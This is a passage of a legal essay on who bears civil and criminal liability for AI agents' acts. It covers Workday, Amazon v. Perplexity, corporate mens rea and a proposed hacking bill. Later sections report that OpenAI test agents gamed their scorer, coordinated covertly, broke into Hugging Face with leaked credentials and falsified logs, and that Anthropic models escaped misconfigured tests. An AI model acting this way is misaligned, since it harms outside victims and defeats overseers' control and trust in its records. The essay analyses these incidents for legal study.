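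By the summer of 2026 no court had decided whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent, or whether its tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin let applicants across the country join the age-discrimination claim, after Workday disclosed that its system had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In June 2026, according to the law firm FMG Law, the court ruled on another motion to dismiss and allowed disability claims based on allegations that the software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can result from illness. Duane Morris, another law firm, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

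In the solvent case, the vendor resembles Workday because its purchasing agent chose the product and settled the price. The catalogue firm is more like the database company. But no statute makes "any agent" of a buyer liable for a fire, so even if the driver proved that the vendor was the buyer's legal agent, he would still need to show that the vendor was negligent or its product defective.

As the buyer's legal agent, the vendor would owe it loyalty and reasonable care. But the law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the job. The vendor knew from tests that its software sometimes skipped data sheets, and a court might attribute that knowledge to a buyer that had never heard of the tests. That would be harsh on the buyer if the vendor had kept the results from its customers.

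### A user's permission and a platform's refusal

*Mobley* shifts liability from the deployer to the vendor. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, however, an appeals court attributed a legally important act to the user rather than the vendor. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on a customer's behalf. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and declined to make the assistant identify itself so that Amazon could block it.

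Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Perplexity's assistant had its users' permission to enter their Amazon accounts, but not Amazon's permission. In March 2026 the trial judge issued an order barring Perplexity's agents from protected parts of the site, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

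The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on August 4. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whose permission counted. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the ruling depended on how the product worked. The assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacted Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who gained access.

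The judges also feared that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but stresses its limits. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service.

Software has no legal standing in either *Mobley* or *Amazon*, yet the courts attributed its acts to different parties. The difference comes mostly from the statutes, since the one in *Mobley* covers agents of employers and the one in *Amazon* covers whoever gains access. *Amazon* therefore doesn't establish that users are generally responsible for what their AI agents do. The ruling also gives vendors a reason to route their agents' actions through customers' devices, although moving the connection doesn't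 change who designed the agent or who understands it. An industry group quoted in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) supported Amazon, but it was right to complain of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator must answer for its agent.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the trial court. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a good deal because the case depended on which computers did what.

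Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If an agent's visit counts as the user's own, the user may also be the one breaking the site's rules. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that people could take on serious legal risk by failing to check whether each service allows their agent. Most shoppers have never read Amazon's conditions and can't see how their assistant identifies itself.

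The buyer in the solvent case doesn't face that problem, because the supplier put its own sales agent online, inviting other firms' software to place orders. If the supplier's terms had required a human to confirm every chemical order, the buyer's permission to its agent would not have overridden them. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not apply to such a dispute, because Comet's assistant worked at a user's direction and through the user's own browser. The purchasing agent started when a stock level fell, months after the manager wrote her instruction, and if it ran on the vendor's servers, a court could more easily find that the vendor was the one who gained access.

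## Corporate crime without a guilty mind

A contract can bind a buyer even if no person read it, but most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so courts look for a guilty person inside it and treat that person's state of mind as the company's. If an AI agent did the act and nobody meant it to, there may be no such person.

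The solvent order was probably careless rather than criminal in this sense, so hacking is a better example. Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent, while looking for a lower price, finds an old password in a forwarded email and uses it to open the supplier's private price list. Nobody at the buyer asked for this or noticed it. A clerk who did the same would probably have committed a crime, and in the United States her employer would probably be guilty too.

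### How a company comes to be guilty

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), after a railway's managers had arranged illegal rebates. Even a firm that forbade the crime can be guilty. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to drop a supplier that would not contribute to a local business association. His managers had twice told him to stay out of the scheme, but an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

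English courts treated far fewer people's minds as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised discounted washing powder, ran out of it and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. The House of Lords held that he was not part of Tesco's "directing mind and will", a phrase that covered the directors and a few others at the top, so Tesco could blame him and escape conviction. This rule favoured large companies, whose directors seldom commit crimes personally. Since December 2023, a company has also been guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was drafted to extend this to all offences.

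American courts have sometimes gone further and upheld a conviction without finding that any one employee knew everything. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The judge told the jury to add up what different employees knew, so if one knew part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew the rest, the bank counted as knowing all of it. Lawyers call this the collective-knowledge doctrine. How far it applies is uncertain, because the appeals court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court, ruling on a civil fraud claim, warned against combining pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees to prove that a company had a guilty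 mind.

### Why these rules fail for an AI agent

Under the American rule, a prosecutor can convict the buyer of opening the price list only if an employee committed the crime. The purchasing agent isn't an employee, and the law doesn't recognize a state of mind in software. The purchasing manager is an employee, but she wrote her instruction months earlier and never knew about the password. So there is no guilty mind to attribute to the buyer, although under *Hilton* the buyer would be guilty if a clerk had done the same thing against orders.

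The British rule fails for the same reason and is also harder to satisfy. It requires a human senior manager to commit the offence, and the buyer's senior managers had even less to do with the password than the purchasing manager did.

Adding up the employees' knowledge doesn't give the company a guilty mind either, because none of them knew any part of what happened. Many crimes also require intent, and even if several employees had each known an innocent fact, their combined knowledge wouldn't show that the company meant to break into a computer.

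Diamantis, in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, points out that these rules work if an employee deliberately designs software to break the law. But he thinks that in most cases everyone involved will be innocent. For example, a lender's software may discriminate by race, or several shops' pricing programs may settle on the same inflated price. He worries that companies will automate too early because they risk prosecution for their employees' misconduct but not their software's. The incentive is real, but he probably overstates it when he writes that automation will remove "most civil and criminal liability", because negligence and product liability don't depend on a guilty mind.

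It can also be hard to establish that a company acted at all. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the death of Wanda Holbrook, a car-plant worker killed in 2015 by a robot that had entered an area where it was not supposed to be. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He couldn't say that any of them had killed her, only that one of them must have done something careless earlier that led to her death. That kind of claim can support a civil suit, but it is usually not enough for a prosecutor who must prove an intentional act.

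### Why separate firms' knowledge does not add up

In the original solvent case, only the buyer's staff knew how warm the bath was, and only the supplier's staff knew the new flash point. If they had all worked for one American company, a prosecutor could have argued that the company knew it was heating a liquid past its flash point. That argument fails here because they worked for two different companies.

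The best reason for adding up employees' knowledge is that a company decides how information moves between its departments, and should not benefit from keeping those departments apart. The buyer had no such power over the supplier. Conspiracy law can connect separate firms only if they agreed to commit a crime, and the buyer and supplier agreed only on a price.

English courts have refused to add up individual faults even inside one company. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Several employees had made mistakes, but the manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed because no one senior enough was guilty. Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a jury looks at how the organization managed its activities. The Act removes the need to find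 one guilty director, but it still judges each organization separately and applies only when somebody dies.

A company does not know everything in the documents it stores. If it did, a vendor that hosts its customers' files would know the secrets of thousands of firms. A prosecutor might still argue that the buyer knew everything in both firms' documents because its purchasing agent held them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge. Any such measure would have to separate facts that a firm's systems routinely use from facts that they only store. The supplier's data sheet would be hard to classify.

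### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

American hacking law is a good test because AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers, including Hugging Face's. The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require different states of mind:

| Offence | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information without authorization | Intent to gain access | None required |
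| Sending code that damages a computer | Knowledge of sending it | Intent to cause damage |
| Damaging a computer after breaking in | Intent to gain access | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss after breaking in | Intent to gain access | None required |

Each of these offences requires that a person meant to break in or knowingly sent harmful code. Recklessness appears only in the third row, where it concerns the damage. The purchasing manager therefore has a defence to every charge.

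Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to the Senate in September 2026, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The replacement shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies an employee's intent, which is what prosecutors lack. Ohm seems to agree. He told the same Senate hearing that having to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

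Treating an AI agent like an employee also doesn't always establish a guilty mind. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. Some of the prompts had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. An employee who was told the same thing and believed it would not have meant to enter anyone's computer without permission. So even a law that treated AI agents exactly like employees might leave Anthropic innocent of hacking, though perhaps guilty of carelessness.

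Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

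Supporters of a prosecution sometimes mention Robert Morris, a student whose program spread out of control in 1988 and disabled part of the early internet. A jury convicted him even though he had not meant to disable anything. His appeal failed because the law required him to intend only the access, not the damage, and he had written the program to get into computers he had no right to use. The labs' case differs from his because their staff intended neither the access nor the damage.

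A prosecutor would also have to show that the company itself gained access. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which attributed the access to the user, could make this harder. According to Ropes & Gray, the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The ruling gives less protection to a lab that runs agents on its own machines, but proof that the lab gained access would not show what anyone intended. During the argument, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia, but the court did not need to answer that question to decide the case.

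### What repeated incidents prove

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know this was possible. After several incidents, he considers another one at least "knowing".

His argument needs a distinction between knowing that some break-in will happen and knowing about a particular one. Suppose a lab runs 20,000 tests a month, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in a break-in. The chance of at least one during the month is

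1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.98.

The lab can be almost certain that a break-in will happen across all its tests, even though the chance in any single test is 0.02 percent. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this awareness of the overall risk statistical knowledge. Courts don't usually treat it as knowledge of each accident. If they did, a builder who has put up enough towers to expect a fatal fall would count as knowingly killing the worker who falls.

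Even real knowledge might not be enough under this statute. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for several of the statute's offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to exclude people who had not set out to break in. Kajunju's argument is therefore weak support for hacking charges. It makes a strong case for recklessness, because a lab that has seen agents escape from its tests and runs the next ones with the same flimsy barriers is consciously taking a risk with other people's computers.

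Recklessness is a lower standard than some experts suggest. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A risk can be substantial even when harm is much less likely than not, particularly if the precaution is easy to take. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That is closer to what American criminal codes usually mean by knowledge.

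Wilful blindness can replace knowledge when someone deliberately avoids learning the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This would cover a vendor's manager who suspects that the agent misuses passwords and switches off its logs so that nobody can check, but not a manager who never thought about passwords, however foolish that was. The doctrine is also limited in a chain of firms, because each firm can leave the logs to someone else without deliberately avoiding anything.

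### Treating the AI agent as part of the company

Diamantis would count the software a company uses to make decisions as part of the company's mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* applies to companies the philosophical thesis that a mind includes any tool that helps enough with thinking, such as an address book that replaces memory. A court would infer the company's state of mind from its pattern of behaviour, as though employees had behaved that way.

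His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes a simpler rule. An algorithm counts as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. The company is then criminally and civilly liable for what the algorithm does, as it would be for a human employee's acts. The buyer gave the purchasing agent its instructions and got the lower price, so under this rule it would be guilty of opening the price list, much as Hilton was guilty of the threat.

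This would remove the advantage of replacing a clerk with software, but it is hard to apply when several companies are behind one agent. The vendor can change the agent's design at any time and earns money from every customer, so it seems to meet both conditions, and the lab may too. If all three companies employ the agent, a firm could get a criminal record because of a password in a customer's email. If only one does, a court needs a way to decide which, and the word "substantial" doesn't provide one.

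Behaviour is also weaker evidence of purpose in software than in people. If a clerk types in someone else's password, she almost certainly means to get in. An agent might do so because it tries any credential it finds, including on sites where it has permission. Diamantis could reply that the result is no harsher than *Hilton*, where the company's managers had tried to prevent the crime. But consistency between the two rules doesn't make either of them fair, and he himself finds the results of the employee rule "not particularly compelling". His later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), sets out criteria for models of such liability and concludes that most available models fail them.

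*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes judging AI programs by objective standards, which avoids the question of what software intends. It treats the programs as acting on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them. A court could ask whether a program behaved with reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, so nobody could lower the standard by using a machine in place of a person.

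The standard of reasonable care works well in civil cases, but the presumption of intent is much harder to use in criminal ones. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of her acts, because the prosecution must prove intent. Congress could avoid this problem by writing an offence that does not require intent, but the offence should then carry a penalty suited to carelessness, and the presumption would be unnecessary.

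A few scholars would prosecute the AI itself. Diamantis replies that algorithms have no bodies to jail and no money to pay fines. Companies have no bodies either, but a fine costs their owners money and gives their managers a reason to change. Any money an AI agent held to pay fines would have come from its deployer, so the deployer would be the one paying. Deleting the agent would punish it no more than uninstalling punishes any other program, and its developer could run another copy the same day.

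### Offences without intent

British law already makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent certain crimes by others. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for fraud has applied to large organizations since September 2025, with a defence of reasonable procedures. The fault lies in how the company is organized, so a prosecutor needn't find a guilty director.

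As drafted, these offences don't cover an AI agent acting alone, because a person must still commit the bribery or fraud, and software can't be dishonest. They do extend to people outside the company's staff who perform services on its behalf. This might include a vendor's engineers if they built an agent to cheat suppliers, though government guidance excludes people who only provide services to the company rather than on its behalf.

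Parliament could remove the need for a human criminal by defining a new offence by its result. For example, a company might be guilty if an AI agent under its control enters a computer without permission, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions. This fits the facts better than a search for intent, because people at the company decided on the agent's permissions and tests. Critics usually object that firms respond with paperwork and that a small firm can't tell in advance what a jury will find reasonable, which is fair but also true of negligence law.

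Health and safety law goes further and would probably already cover the solvent fire. Under the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer commits an offence if it exposes people it does not employ to risks that it could reasonably have avoided, and it has to prove that it could not practicably have done more. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a contractor's employee was cleaning a tank at a chemical plant with acetone when a light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction, although the injured man was not the owner's employee. If the solvent fire had happened in Britain, the buyer would be in much the same position towards the haulage driver, whether a clerk or an AI agent had ordered the liquid.

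Such offences work because they concern a known danger in a place that somebody runs. Legislators have been reluctant to extend strict liability to crimes in general, and Diamantis cites a legal encyclopedia's remark that it has a "generally disfavored status". Conviction without fault is easiest to defend when the penalty is small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse whose cleaning he had delegated.

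Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat hacking by a company's agents as an unfair business practice, a civil violation that doesn't require proof of intent. However, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, so its main power would be to order changes and penalize the company if it disobeyed.

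### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill, would amend the hacking statute. They announced it on October 1, 2026, and Graham reported that day that it had been introduced. It is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The bill has separate tests for operators, who correspond roughly to deployers, and for developers. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarizes them as follows:

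| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | Knows that the agent will cause the harm "recklessly" | Knows or should know that the agent is able to hack |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

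The operator test is puzzling in this form because it attributes recklessness to software. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply as liability for "reckless deployment" by users and "reckless design" by AI firms. The difference could decide cases, because an operator that has seen and ignored warnings already risks liability under a recklessness standard, but could still plead ignorance if the law required it to know that its agent would do harm.

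The developer test is much stricter than the present statute. Every leading lab knows that its best models can hack, so its state of mind would rarely be in dispute, and a trial would be about its safeguards. The test therefore resembles a failure-to-prevent offence with the burden of proof on the prosecution. It would address Kajunju's point about repeated incidents, since each one makes it harder to defend weak safeguards as reasonable. The objection is that "should know" is a negligence standard, and prison is a severe penalty for carelessness. A fine on the company would be easier to justify. Bailey raised a different doubt in Johnson's article, that such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. An offence of recklessly releasing software that breaks into computers would address his concern, because it would cover a badly contained worm as well as an AI agent.

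If the purchasing agent opened the supplier's price list, the bill would treat the firms differently. The buyer, as operator, would probably escape liability under either version of the bill's test, because it had no reason to expect a break-in. The vendor would have to explain why its agent could use any password it found. The lab might also count as a developer, depending on whether the bill's definition covers a firm that supplies only the model. A prosecutor would also have to show some damage or loss, but the existing statute counts the cost of investigating a break-in, which the supplier would almost certainly have to pay.

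## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. The incident was similar to the invented example of the purchasing agent that opened a supplier's price list, but on a far larger scale. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in, but the plaintiffs in two lawsuits now argue that OpenAI is responsible.

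### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The best account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on July 8 and meant to keep them isolated from each other. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat.

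About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do.

The agents used Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the internet. Within 13 hours of first running code on Hugging Face's servers, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, according to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They also obtained confidential information, including more credentials. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* estimates that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

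OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that by then the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it.

It is less clear what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. According to the complaint Bot Mutiny describes, agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal OpenAI service on June 26. OpenAI shut down that service on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to 13, so they can't say much about the previous six weeks. Their work is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI should have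 expected.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that the changes were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But a court that relies on an agent's log may need to ask whether the agent could have altered it.

### The two lawsuits

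Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued first, in San Francisco Superior Court. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in the same court seven weeks later.

| | LASST | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices, based partly on California's computer-crime law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
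| What OpenAI allegedly knew | That its agents were out of control, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | That its models were dangerous. It also "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped |
| What the plaintiff wants | An injunction and attorneys' fees, but no damages | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

California's computer-crime law forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously. But removing that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

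This will be hard to prove if OpenAI really did learn of the attack from its victim. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes LASST's case as a claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Even if that is true, knowing in June that agents had escaped is different from knowing in July that they were inside Hugging Face. LASST also argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This argument may not depend on what OpenAI knew, because California's Unfair Competition Law also forbids unfair business practices that break no other law.

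Bonta's case avoids most of this difficulty. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict control. He doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in to prove this. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on whether a court counts one violation for the whole attack, one for each of the 700 agents or one for each customer whom OpenAI misled.

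The public nuisance claim is bolder. A public nuisance harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory fouls a town's air. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the doctrine to three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face is over. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests continue to endanger every computer connected to the internet. He may well be right about the risk, but a court would have to treat the chance of another attack as a nuisance in itself.

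OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". It says Bonta is singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a poor defence. If the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had reason to guard against it. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that other labs were no more careful. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

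OpenAI and Bonta also disagree about how open the company has been. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who describes an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal about its agents while withholding what its managers knew.

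Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by early December. LASST may gain less from an injunction than it hopes. One of the orders it wants would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" access other people's computers, through AI agents or otherwise. OpenAI could obey that order and still have the same accident again. An order requiring particular precautions, such as a secure test environment and constant monitoring, would be easier to enforce and more likely to prevent an attack.

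### Who can sue when the victim does not

The obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face, which could probably sue under California's computer-crime law because the law lets the owner of a computer or of data sue for its losses. A customer could probably sue too if it lost something because the agents copied its private data. But Hugging Face had not sued when LASST filed its complaint. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed this to "structural reasons" that he did not specify. In general, a hacked company may not want to expose its own security failures in court or fall out with a firm it does business with, and firms in an agent chain often have both reasons not to sue.

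LASST therefore had to identify an injury of its own. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in.

This argument is stronger than it first appears. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to a health insurer's policy. The Supreme Court of California held that such costs can count as a loss if the organization was pursuing an existing mission and was not preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably say that lawyers who study an incident and then sue over it were preparing to sue. It can add that the insurer's policy affected the association's own members, while LASST has no comparable connection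 to Hugging Face.

AB 316 covers artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". If LASST's diverted hours don't count as harm, the statute may not help it, however badly the agents harmed Hugging Face.

On November 12, four other non-profits tried the same route, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. A LASST lawyer is among their counsel. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and then lists incidents involving other targets and another company's models. Suing several companies avoids singling out OpenAI, but each added defendant makes it harder to trace a non-profit's lost hours to any one of them.

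An attorney general doesn't need a personal loss to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta's suit could go ahead even if a court decided that LASST had no right to bring its own. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, state attorneys general told the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve evidence. Alabama has since opened an investigation.

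Public enforcement is probably the best remedy when a victim stays silent, but officials have limited time and tend to pursue prominent cases. They also have to find out what happened, and California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Hugging Face detected this attack, but a smaller company might not have.

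### The facts and the argument from lost control

Matthias argues that the makers of a learning machine are not responsible for what it does, because they can't predict or control its particular acts. Bonta partly agrees, describing OpenAI's models in his complaint as unpredictable and prone to destructive and deceptive behaviour. But he also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and mocks "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines.

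These claims are consistent if they concern different things. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would look for clues about its scorer on Hugging Face. But anyone who tests a model's ability to hack without its usual safeguards can foresee that it may hack something outside the test. The obvious precaution is to make sure that the agents can't get out and that someone will notice if they do.

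One of the outside investigators was nonetheless surprised. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the break-in "an absolutely wild incident". An expert's surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to foresee, and it should make a court wary of hindsight. But someone could easily be surprised that hundreds of agents organized themselves on a shared message board without being surprised that one of them might escape. OpenAI only needed to foresee a possible escape to take precautions.

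The alleged facts most weaken the claim that OpenAI lacked control. OpenAI chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and decided when the tests would run. If LASST's dates are right, it also shut down a compromised service on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later. It therefore controlled the risk in Himmelreich's sense, even if it did not control which company the agents entered. OpenAI might reply that it believed the shutdown had solved the problem. A court would then have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, which depends on what people at OpenAI checked and little on how autonomous the agents were.

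How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on whether it ignored a warning or missed it. If managers carried on after seeing that agents had escaped, they were probably reckless. If nobody saw the signs because the monitoring was poor, the company was careless, but perhaps no individual deserves severe punishment. Someone who shares Danaher's concern about retribution could then say that a gap remains.

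Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is a strong reason to demand better precautions now. But unless OpenAI knew about enough of those incidents before the July attack, the number doesn't help to prove that the company should have expected the attack.

Neither plaintiff asks a court to hold the agents responsible, so neither challenges Matthias's claim that the machine is not responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that agents' written reasoning described the attack as out of scope and unethical. This finding is mainly relevant to OpenAI's monitoring and doesn't show that software can deserve blame. A program or a person reading those transcripts as they appeared would have had a clear warning.

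### One company in every role

OpenAI was the lab, the vendor and the deployer. It trained the models, set up the tests, ran the agents for its own purposes and kept the logs. No court has to decide, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, whether a customer's instruction or a user's permission means the access should be attributed to someone else. OpenAI also can't say that it relied on a customer to switch on a safeguard. Many employees presumably contributed, but both plaintiffs sued the organization, so they don't have to identify an individual who should have stopped the tests.

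This makes responsibility easy to assign in this case, even if the plaintiffs lose for other reasons. If a court dismisses LASST's suit because the group suffered no loss of its own, it will not have decided who is responsible for an agent. A ruling against OpenAI would confirm that a company is responsible for agents it built and ran itself, which few people doubt.

Responsibility is harder to assign when those roles belong to different firms. If a lab supplies the model, a security company builds the test and a cloud provider runs it, AB 316 doesn't specify which of them should check that the test environment is sealed.

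*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents closer to this one, in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organizations' systems. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a configuration error had connected to the internet. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards.

A victim of one of these intrusions could blame the partner for building a faulty test and Anthropic for running unrestrained models in a test it had not properly checked. Each firm could reply that it had relied on the other. That excuse would be weaker for any test run after the first error was discovered, because both firms then had a reason to check. For earlier tests, responsibility depends largely on which firm had agreed to verify the connection.

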